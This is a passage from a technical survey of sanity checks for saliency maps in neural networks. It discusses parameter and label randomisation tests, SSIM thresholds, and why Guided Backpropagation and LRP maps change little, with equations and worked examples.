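For a fixed filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an evenly coloured region, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient is different.

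A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the pixels have the value 1 in the left half of a long row and 3 in the right half, and the filter adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour. This gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the left half and 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 in the right half, so the ReLU is active in both. The result is negative only at the last pixel before the step, where 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and this switches the ReLU off. The gradient is 0 at the last two pixels before the step, 2 at the first pixel after it, and 1 everywhere else. The gradient map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

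This analysis shows that a convolutional network's structure can produce edges by itself. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to networks with many convolutional layers. They add that untrained networks already have useful features, since other researchers have used randomly initialised networks, fitted to a single image, to remove noise and fill in missing areas. A map that ignores the weights might therefore still reflect the architecture. But the one-layer analysis cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation fails, because that analysis concerns the ordinary gradient, which passes the test in deep networks.

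### Why Guided Backpropagation changes so little

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) give a better explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They argue that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whatever class the user asks about.

Their analysis begins with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, all with random weights. Let $y_j$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ one of $N$ filters, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class score. Up to a scaling factor, the map is

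$$s(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^\top \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_{ij})\; w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]$$

The matrix $D_j^\top$ puts each patch back in its place in the image. For the ordinary gradient, $h(v) = v$. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, so it uses $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$.

The random filters point in all directions, but a ReLU is active only for those that point roughly towards the patch. When we average the active filters, their sideways components cancel and only the direction of the patch remains. If each weight has mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then

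$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Each active filter thus contributes a rough copy of the patch, multiplied by $h(v_{ij})$. With the ordinary gradient, these multipliers are positive as often as negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation has no negative multipliers, so the copies add up and the patches together approximate the original image, whichever class the score belongs to.

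The reconstruction also relies on the patches being small. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, which is 150,528 values at 224 × 224 pixels, so averaging would need far more units.

Their experiments support this. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat on a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters, but only noise on a fully connected network with random weights and 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

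Nie and colleagues also tested the theory on a related method, DeconvNet, which discards negative signals on the way back but does not check whether each unit was active. According to the theory, DeconvNet should give noise in the small random network. They predicted that it would recover the image if they added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small area, because max-pooling tends to select active units. When they added it, the noise turned into a recognisable picture.

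Trained networks need a further argument because their weights are not random. Trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Higher layers filter out more of the background, leaving a cleaned-up version of the image. In the trained VGG-16, the units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights. Nie and colleagues infer that backpropagating from any of these units gives nearly the same picture, so it hardly matters which ones a class relies on. This part of the account is an unproven approximation supported by histograms.

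They tested it on VGG-16 in several ways:

- For 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed much more, on average, than the Guided Backpropagation maps.
- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.
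- They loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random. The Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as in the fully trained network.
- They randomised single layers. A random first convolutional layer blurred the Guided Backpropagation map, while a random layer near the top of the convolutional stack left it clean.

The last two results match the 2018 paper's corrected finding that the map depends on the lower layers but not the higher ones. They came from separate experiments on a different network, which makes that finding more credible.

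Sixt and colleagues extended the analysis to other methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. They examined eight, including Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and LRP, and found that the maps from seven of them do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

Among these methods, their proof covers the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance along positive contributions only. Under this rule, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any starting pattern into the same final pattern, differing only in overall size.

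For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely on the left is split 52 to 48 between left and right, and relevance that started entirely on the right is split 48 to 52. The final pattern retains little information about where the relevance started, which was the only thing that distinguished one class from another.

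The proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose backward pass uses negative weights as well as positive ones. Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method. The proof also does not cover the ε-rule version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions and can be equivalent to gradient times input. LRP therefore fails the test under some rules but not others.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps differently, as representing the input information used in the decision rather than scoring the inputs. It also notes that these methods have helped people detect spurious correlations, which suggests that the maps contain more than the photograph. This interpretation could explain why a map can be useful yet barely change when the model is given new weights. However, it does not make Guided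 Backpropagation a valid attribution method, since an attribution is by definition a score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still give Guided Backpropagation as their example of a method that fails because of a modified backward rule.

### What absolute values hide

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients received no clear verdict in 2018 because the result depends on whether researchers keep the signs of the scores. A linear model with four pixels and no constant term shows how:

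| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Original weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Original map | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| New weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| New map | 8 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

The new weights change the class score from 5 to 9. They also turn pixel 2 from evidence against the class into evidence for it, and do the reverse to pixel 3. But the absolute values in both maps are (8, 4, 2, 1), so their rank correlation is 1 and the method seems insensitive to the weights.

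With the signs kept, the ranks from lowest to highest are (4, 1, 3, 2) for the original map and (4, 3, 1, 2) for the new one. The differences are 0, −2, 2 and 0, and their squares sum to 8. The rank correlation is therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{4 \times (16 - 1)} = 0.2$$

Integrated Gradients gives the same maps here if the baseline is black. In a linear model the gradient is $w$ at every point on the path, so

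$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues print half this value because of an error in the integral. The error doesn't affect rank correlations, but it would break completeness. The original map sums to 5, the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline, while half of it would sum to only 2.5.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already raised the problem of signs in *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop paper. They repeated the cascading test for Integrated Gradients on 50 MNIST digits. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed close to 1 when they used absolute values, but fell to 0 when they kept the signs.

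They identified a second cause of the high correlation. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the model's weights. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 when half of the positions are set to zero in both.

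Sundararajan and Taly therefore left out the black pixels. The correlation on absolute values then dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, but levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers, which gave an average correlation of 0.424. The image is a factor in both maps, so some similarity is unavoidable.

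They concluded that Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights and that the workshop paper had not shown otherwise. They did not conclude that the method is trustworthy, and they tested only this method, on one simple dataset. Adebayo and colleagues later reported both versions of the correlation, and in the expanded paper the signed version for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Binder and colleagues agree that signs should be kept where they carry meaning.

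The reply settles the numerical question but only partly answers the concern about what people see. Many maps show absolute values, in which a viewer can still make out the digit or the bird after randomisation has erased everything the network learned. Sundararajan and Taly propose showing positive and negative scores separately. In their pictures, the scores highlight whole strokes of a digit for the original network but only disjointed pieces for the randomised one. They accept that maps for human viewers need further work.

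However, some of the remaining similarity is legitimate. A black pixel adds nothing to a linear model's score under any weights, so two correct maps of contributions must both give it a value of zero.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the test to networks that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. Such a network has several outputs to explain for each object, namely its class and the coordinates of its box. They applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each to three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0). They randomised a growing share of the weights, starting from the last layers, and compared the maps for 15 photographs.

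They scored the changes by eye out of 7, using six criteria such as whether the map's texture changed and whether the random network's map still picked out only the object in question. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5, but both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. The random Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the Guided Backpropagation maps, and this pattern also kept their SSIM high.

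The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a pass. According to its discussion of the results, all the methods pass the parameter randomisation test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass both this test and the shuffled-label test.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scores on Faster R-CNN count against this, because the choice of method made a large difference there. They attribute the good result for Guided Backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0 to the detector's lack of ReLUs. Without ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation has no negative signals to discard and reduces to the ordinary gradient.

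## What a pass or fail under parameter randomisation shows

A parameter randomisation test needs a rule for how much a map has to change for the method to pass. Adebayo and colleagues did not set one in 2018 and relied on visual inspection and plots of similarity scores. Later researchers proposed a threshold, but others doubted whether the amount of change measures faithfulness.

### How much change counts as a pass

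Sriram and Conati count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original map falls below 0.99. They define a method's sensitivity to one layer, for one image, as 1 minus the SSIM after randomising that layer. They then average over all layers $L$ and images $I$:

$$S = \frac{1}{|I|\,|L|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{l \in L}\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}_{il}\big)$$

A method passes if $S$ is at least 0.01. All seven methods passed on all five networks. The seven were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LIME.

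The threshold comes from a scale that Zhou Wang and others developed in 2004 to judge image quality. The last column below shows the results of applying Sriram and Conati's rule to it.

| SSIM | How similar people find the images | Does the map count as changed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | Excellent | No |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | Good | Yes |
| 0.88 to 0.95 | Fair | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.88 | Poor | Yes |
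| Below 0.5 | Bad | Yes |

A map can therefore pass while its similarity to the original is still "good". Unrelated maps have an SSIM of about zero, far below the threshold. The ratings also came from people who compared low-resolution and high-resolution images, so they may not apply to attribution maps.

Averaging over layers makes the rule even more lenient. Inception v3 has 17 randomised versions in this test. If a map stays identical in 16 of them and has an SSIM of 0.83 in the other, its average sensitivity is 0.17 / 17 = 0.01. The map passes even though it does not respond to 16 of the 17 layers. Sriram and Conati define a stricter criterion for single images, under which the map must respond to every layer, but they base their overall verdict on the average.

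The threshold for passing the parameter randomisation test is deliberately low, because the test was designed to check whether attribution maps change at all. Some uses may need a stricter threshold. Failing such an easy test would be strong evidence against a method, but passing it rules out very little.

Even a large change can be misleading if the attribution method is random. LIME had a sensitivity of 1.0 on ResNet50, the highest possible value. Sriram and Conati suggest that LIME's simple model responds strongly to changes in the network, but say this needs further investigation. LIME also greys out patches at random, so two runs on the same network can give different maps. Running it twice on the unchanged network would show how much of the score comes from this randomness.

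*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method that uses random masks. After one layer was randomised, the rank correlations with the original map were 0.09, 0.30 and 0.11, depending on the order of randomisation. The paper takes these low values as confirmation that the method depends on the learned parameters. That conclusion would be safer alongside the correlation between two runs on the trained network, because the random masks could also make maps differ between runs.

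### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues object that the test rewards noise. In the SSIM formula, the fraction for overall level is never greater than 1, because $2m_Am_B \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$. The fraction for pattern is

$$\frac{k_2 + 2v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Assume that the covariance $v_{AB}$ is zero or positive, meaning that the two patterns do not tend to be opposites. For given means and variances, the absolute value of SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

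$$\frac{k_2}{v_A + v_B + k_2}$$

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice for $k_2$ is 0.0009. If each map has a variance of 0.02, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0409, or about 0.02. Low similarity counts as good in this test, so two maps of unrelated noise get a nearly perfect score.

A method does not have to produce pure noise to benefit. Suppose that a map contains a pattern with a variance of 0.02 that does not depend on the weights at all. Without noise, the map is the same before and after randomisation, and its SSIM is 1. Now add unrelated noise, also with a variance of 0.02, to both maps. The covariance is still 0.02, but each map's variance is now 0.04. If the means are equal, SSIM falls to

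$$\frac{0.0009 + 2 \times 0.02}{0.0009 + 0.04 + 0.04} \approx 0.51$$

The method now seems much more sensitive to the model, although the added noise contains no information about the model. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score cannot separate the effect of randomisation from the amount of noise in a method's maps.

The gradient's values in ReLU networks resemble noise. Gradient times input has the same problem, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Binder and colleagues argue that this noise explains why some gradient-based methods get the lowest SSIM values in the randomisation test.

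Other similarity measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps after scaling each to an average squared score of 1. For unrelated maps with means close to zero, that difference is about 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. Both noise and unrelated informative maps would produce this value, so it does not show on its own that these methods are noisy.

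The gradient is the same every time for a given network and image, so running the method twice would not settle the matter, though it would for LIME. The gradient's specks do depend on the weights, but perhaps so erratically that a viewer can learn nothing useful from the dependence.

### Why a faithful map should change only partly

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns cascading randomisation, which begins at the output and leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. They write the network as

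$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomisation. These shared zeros make the maps similar, just as the black background did in Sundararajan and Taly's experiment with handwritten digits.

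They illustrate this with VGG-16, keeping the network up to layer 12 and randomising the later layers five times. In LRP maps of three photographs, the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick remained visible after randomisation, while a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant. The lake and the lawn already had little weight in maps computed directly from layer 12.

The maps are weaker evidence than the argument about ignored pixels. Binder and colleagues used a version of LRP that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues had shown that a rule which passes relevance only along positive contributions loses information about the later layers. Some of the structure that survived may therefore come from the attribution method rather than the network. The argument does not depend on LRP, but its strength depends on how many pixels the lower layers ignore.

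Skip connections are another reason to expect similarity. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, and the skip connection carries the copy. Randomising a layer inside the block leaves the copy unchanged. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

$$\hat{f}(x;\theta) = A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta$. Suppose that $B$ supplies 9 of the 10 points in a class score. Randomising $\theta$ might change the last point to −1 and the total to 8, but a faithful map should still show where the 9 points came from. In ResNet-34, they found a clear correlation between the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after they randomised a single layer. When they did this in the last block, the LRP map hardly changed, because most of it came through the skip connection.

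Sriram and Conati's test randomises one layer at a time and includes two residual networks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had low sensitivity on both networks. Skip connections may explain part of this, but they cannot explain all of it, because the two methods also had low sensitivity on VGG16, which has none.

Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Consider a unit that receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. Give the unit random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

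$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent when there are equal numbers of small and large activations, and still only about 9 per cent when there are nine times as many small ones. A region that strongly activates the last intact layer will therefore probably matter to the randomised network too. The theorem covers only a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on example maps to extend the conclusion to whole networks.

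These arguments weaken the case against a map that keeps some of its structure when the upper layers are random, but not the case against a map that hardly changes at all. Nie and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for two classes in an intact network. The arguments do not explain this result, because the comparison involves no random weights.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. They think the similarity score can indicate whether randomisation affects the map, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods. This distinction is sound because nobody knows how much a faithful map should change in a given network. If a faithful map would have an SSIM of 0.4 after randomisation, a method that scores 0.1 is not better than one that scores 0.4.

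Critics also question the test's practical relevance, since people who use a trained model have no reason to randomise it. But someone who uses attribution maps to find faults in a network needs the maps to look different when the network is faulty, and a random network is an extreme case of a faulty one.

Two improvements to the parameter randomisation test have been suggested: comparing the attribution maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, and leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. Both require adjustments for each architecture, so the test would no longer apply in the same way to every network.

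### Dependence on the task and the network

The outcome can also depend on the classifier's task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a plain background. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. If so, both maps should highlight it, and their similarity is weak evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object near the centre.

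Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images researchers use in the test, so the effect of the model on the map gets mixed up with the effect of the task. They propose measuring the change over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $E(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The probability gives more weight to tasks in which the image is likely to occur. The original test is the special case with just one ordinary task.

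They then built tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image:

- **Half digits:** They deleted the bottom half of randomly chosen MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes:** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to recognise.
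- **Pairs of photographs:** They placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. A ResNet18 that they fine-tuned on this task reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that parameter randomisation gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and that it may be too weak a condition to distinguish between methods.

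The examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but not the narrower finding that it ignores the upper layers, because the random networks' lower layers were random too. The comparison with the network before fine-tuning is stronger evidence against the narrower finding, since that network already had trained lower layers, but fine-tuning can change those layers too. The evidence is also limited to example maps without similarity scores, so it does not show how often the maps differ this clearly.

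Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, compared Integrated Gradients on Inception, an image classifier, and on BERT, a language model they trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They also computed each map without multiplying the averaged gradient by $(x_i - x'_i)$, the difference between the input and the baseline.

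On images, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised Inception from the top, the maps without this factor soon looked random, while the maps with it still showed the photograph and had almost twice the SSIM. On text, both versions changed soon after randomisation began. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, so the word scores retain little of the input's structure.

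One study concludes that attribution maps are more sensitive to parameter randomisation for text than for images. However, this comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The study also computed Spearman correlation for both, and it was close to zero after randomisation in both cases, so the difference largely disappears by that measure. The study also used only ten examples for each model.

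One recommended check is to compare maps with and without the input factor to see how much structure the factor adds. This is useful, but the two maps measure different things. Without the factor, the map shows an average gradient, and its scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

The maps for the trained and randomised networks may differ partly because the method explains the randomised network badly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 in the trained network to more than 12 million partway through the randomisation. They suggest that random weights made the network's output less smooth, which made the gradients noisier and the numerical approximation of the integral less accurate. Infidelity also grows when the outputs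 themselves get larger, so the explanations probably worsened by less than this increase suggests.

### Repaired versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modifications to the parameter randomisation test. The smooth version reduces noise before comparing the maps, and the efficient version replaces the comparison with a measure of complexity. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for both.

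The smooth version adds random noise $g_j$ to the image $N$ times, averages the maps for each network, and compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{SSIM}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(x+g_j; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(x+g_j; \hat{f})\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained network and $\hat{f}$ is the randomised one. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 noisy copies, because using more changed the results little. Averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably but hardly affected that of Guided Backpropagation or the z⁺-rule of LRP, as Binder and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

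But the gap between methods narrowed only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. The smooth version also evaluates an averaged map that users of the original method never see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of a method, and that removing it could bias the result.

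The parameter randomisation test was run from the input upwards, because randomising the lower layers first prevents the network from passing its learned features on to the random layers. In a separate comparison of this order with the usual one, which starts at the output, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in both. The attributions from all methods changed more when randomisation began at the input, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, also changed.

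Hedström and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the new order, though they call for more evidence. However, Guided Backpropagation is known to depend on the lower layers, so randomising those first will make it look sensitive. The test can then no longer reveal that the map does not depend on the upper layers, which was the main fault that the original order exposed.

The efficient version computes only two maps, one for the trained network and one for a completely random network. It measures the relative rise in complexity $\xi$:

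$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the two maps. Hedström and colleagues divide the range of scores into $B = 100$ bins, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. If the original map's scores fall equally into two bins and the random network's into four, the complexity rises from $\log 2$ to $\log 4$. The result is then 1, which means that complexity has doubled. A higher value is better, assuming that a random network should give a less orderly map.

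This deals with pure noise, which scores about zero because it is equally complex before and after randomisation. But the bins record how many pixels have each attribution score, not where those pixels are. If randomisation moved the highlighted region from a cat to a dog but left those counts unchanged, complexity would stay the same and the test would miss the move. It therefore measures something different from the original test.

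Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten attribution methods and a random control on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. The random control generally did worse than in the original test, as it should, but LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes ranked slightly below it. The test is therefore not a secure basis for ranking methods.

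They also evaluated the tests themselves. A reliable test should give similar results after a tiny disturbance to the image or the weights, and different results after a severe one. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, each repaired version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons. The gains were often small compared with the variation between runs, and no version scored above 0.74. All the attribution methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all passed the yes-or-no test, as they had for Sriram and Conati.

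*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a paper on classifying remote sensing images, uses the efficient version of the parameter randomisation test alongside a test that compares the maps for two classes by SSIM. The combination makes sense because the second test, unlike the first, is sensitive to where the attribution falls and needs no random weights.

### When similarity measures disagree

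A method can pass by one similarity measure and fail by another. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that this happened in the 2018 experiments, where some scores distinguished between maps that looked very similar.

A recent example is SplitLRP, which Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, developed. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks that have no negative weights and whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. SplitLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to this pair. To test it, they randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and compared the maps before and after:

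| Measure | Similarity | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| HOG correlation | About 0.99 | The edges stayed in place |
| Spearman correlation, with signs | About 1.00 | The order of the pixels stayed the same |
| SSIM | About 0.45 to 0.56 | The maps differ considerably |

By Sriram and Conati's threshold, SplitLRP would pass easily. By rank correlation, it fails almost completely.

A change in scale can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose that randomisation divides every score in a map by four. The pixels keep their order, so Spearman correlation is 1, and the edges stay in place, so the HOG correlation is 1 as well. If the means are zero and the small constants are negligible, SSIM is

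$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{1 + \big(\tfrac{1}{4}\big)^2} \approx 0.47$$

If the two maps differ only in scale, scaling both to the same range before comparing them would bring SSIM back to 1. A low SSIM may therefore mean only that the scores have become larger or smaller, with no change in where the map locates the evidence.

Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitLRP as fairly insensitive to randomisation, which is consistent with the rank correlation. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make gradients grow so large that changes in the last layers hardly matter. Their explanation fits Sixt and colleagues' analysis of matrices without negative entries.

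For Integrated Gradients, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' image experiments, Spearman correlation fell to about zero as soon as they randomised the last layer, while SSIM stayed well above zero because the input factor preserved the outlines. So neither measure is stricter in general. Spearman correlation is unaffected by changes in scale that preserve the ranking of the pixels, and SSIM can stay high when the same shapes remain visible with different scores.

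Zimmermann and Loho also tested two related methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, whose maps changed more than those of every established method in the comparison. They describe this as evidence of "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights", although they cite Binder and colleagues' objections in the same passage. The low similarity shows that the two methods respond to the last three layers, but not that they are more faithful than the others, since a noisier method could have produced even lower similarity.

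## Changing the training data

Researchers can change the training data to get a trained network that has learned something different, whereas a network with random weights cannot classify anything. They may shuffle the labels, plant a cue that the network has to use, or delete the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest.

### Shuffled labels

The label randomisation test compares two networks with the same architecture. In the 2018 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues trained one on the true labels and the other on a copy of the data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They continued until the second network classified more than 95 per cent of its training images "correctly". On new images it did no better than guessing, because it could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising individual images. They then computed maps from both networks for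 the same test images, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

- The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially.
- The Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected.
- The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.
- With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign, but the digit's shape remained clear.

As in the parameter randomisation test, MNIST's black background helps to explain the last result. These two methods give the background a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so the map looks like a digit. A viewer may take this as a sign that the network recognised the digit, although it had learned nothing general about digits.

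This test complements weight randomisation because every layer of the second network has been trained. Intact lower layers therefore cannot explain an unchanged map, whereas they can when only the upper layers are random. Some overlap between maps is still legitimate, as it is with random weights.

A pass is harder to interpret, because two networks trained on the true labels may also give different maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that maps can vary between training runs that differ only in starting weights and data order. Comparing the maps from two networks trained on the true labels would show how much of the change comes from the labels.

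Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried a milder version in which they flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a dataset of birds and dogs. They then compared the maps for the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would be little help in finding labelling errors. However, the network's training accuracy was 93.2 per cent. If accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have learned only about a third of them. A faithful map should change little for an image whose wrong label the network had not learned.

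### Planted cues

Shuffling the labels can show that a map changed, but not that it marks the right pixels. To check that, researchers need to know what evidence the network uses, which they can try to control by planting a cue in the training images.

In the same 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified 97 per cent of backgrounds correctly with no animal present. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with a reference that marked the whole background and none of the animal. For 13 methods, the SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08. Both are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

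A second reference weighted the background by the method's own map of the background alone. All 15 methods now scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest (0.98). The study concludes that the methods can identify a spurious background. But the second reference comes partly from the method under test, so a high score may largely show that the method's own maps are consistent with each other.

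Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the reference against which maps are judged. They trained a network on this dataset and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together, so a map that marks the animal could be correct. Even the background reveals the animal if it has a dog-shaped hole in it.

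To address this, they weaken the original link between image and label before adding the cue. For two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then add the cue according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled positive. With $r = 0.5$, the label is independent of the original content, so a network that does better than chance must use the cue. On a test set of 200 images, the probability of getting at least 95 per cent right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

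Zhou and colleagues measure the share of attribution that falls in the cue's region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features. The region includes every place where a cue could appear, even in images without one, because a missing watermark is also evidence.

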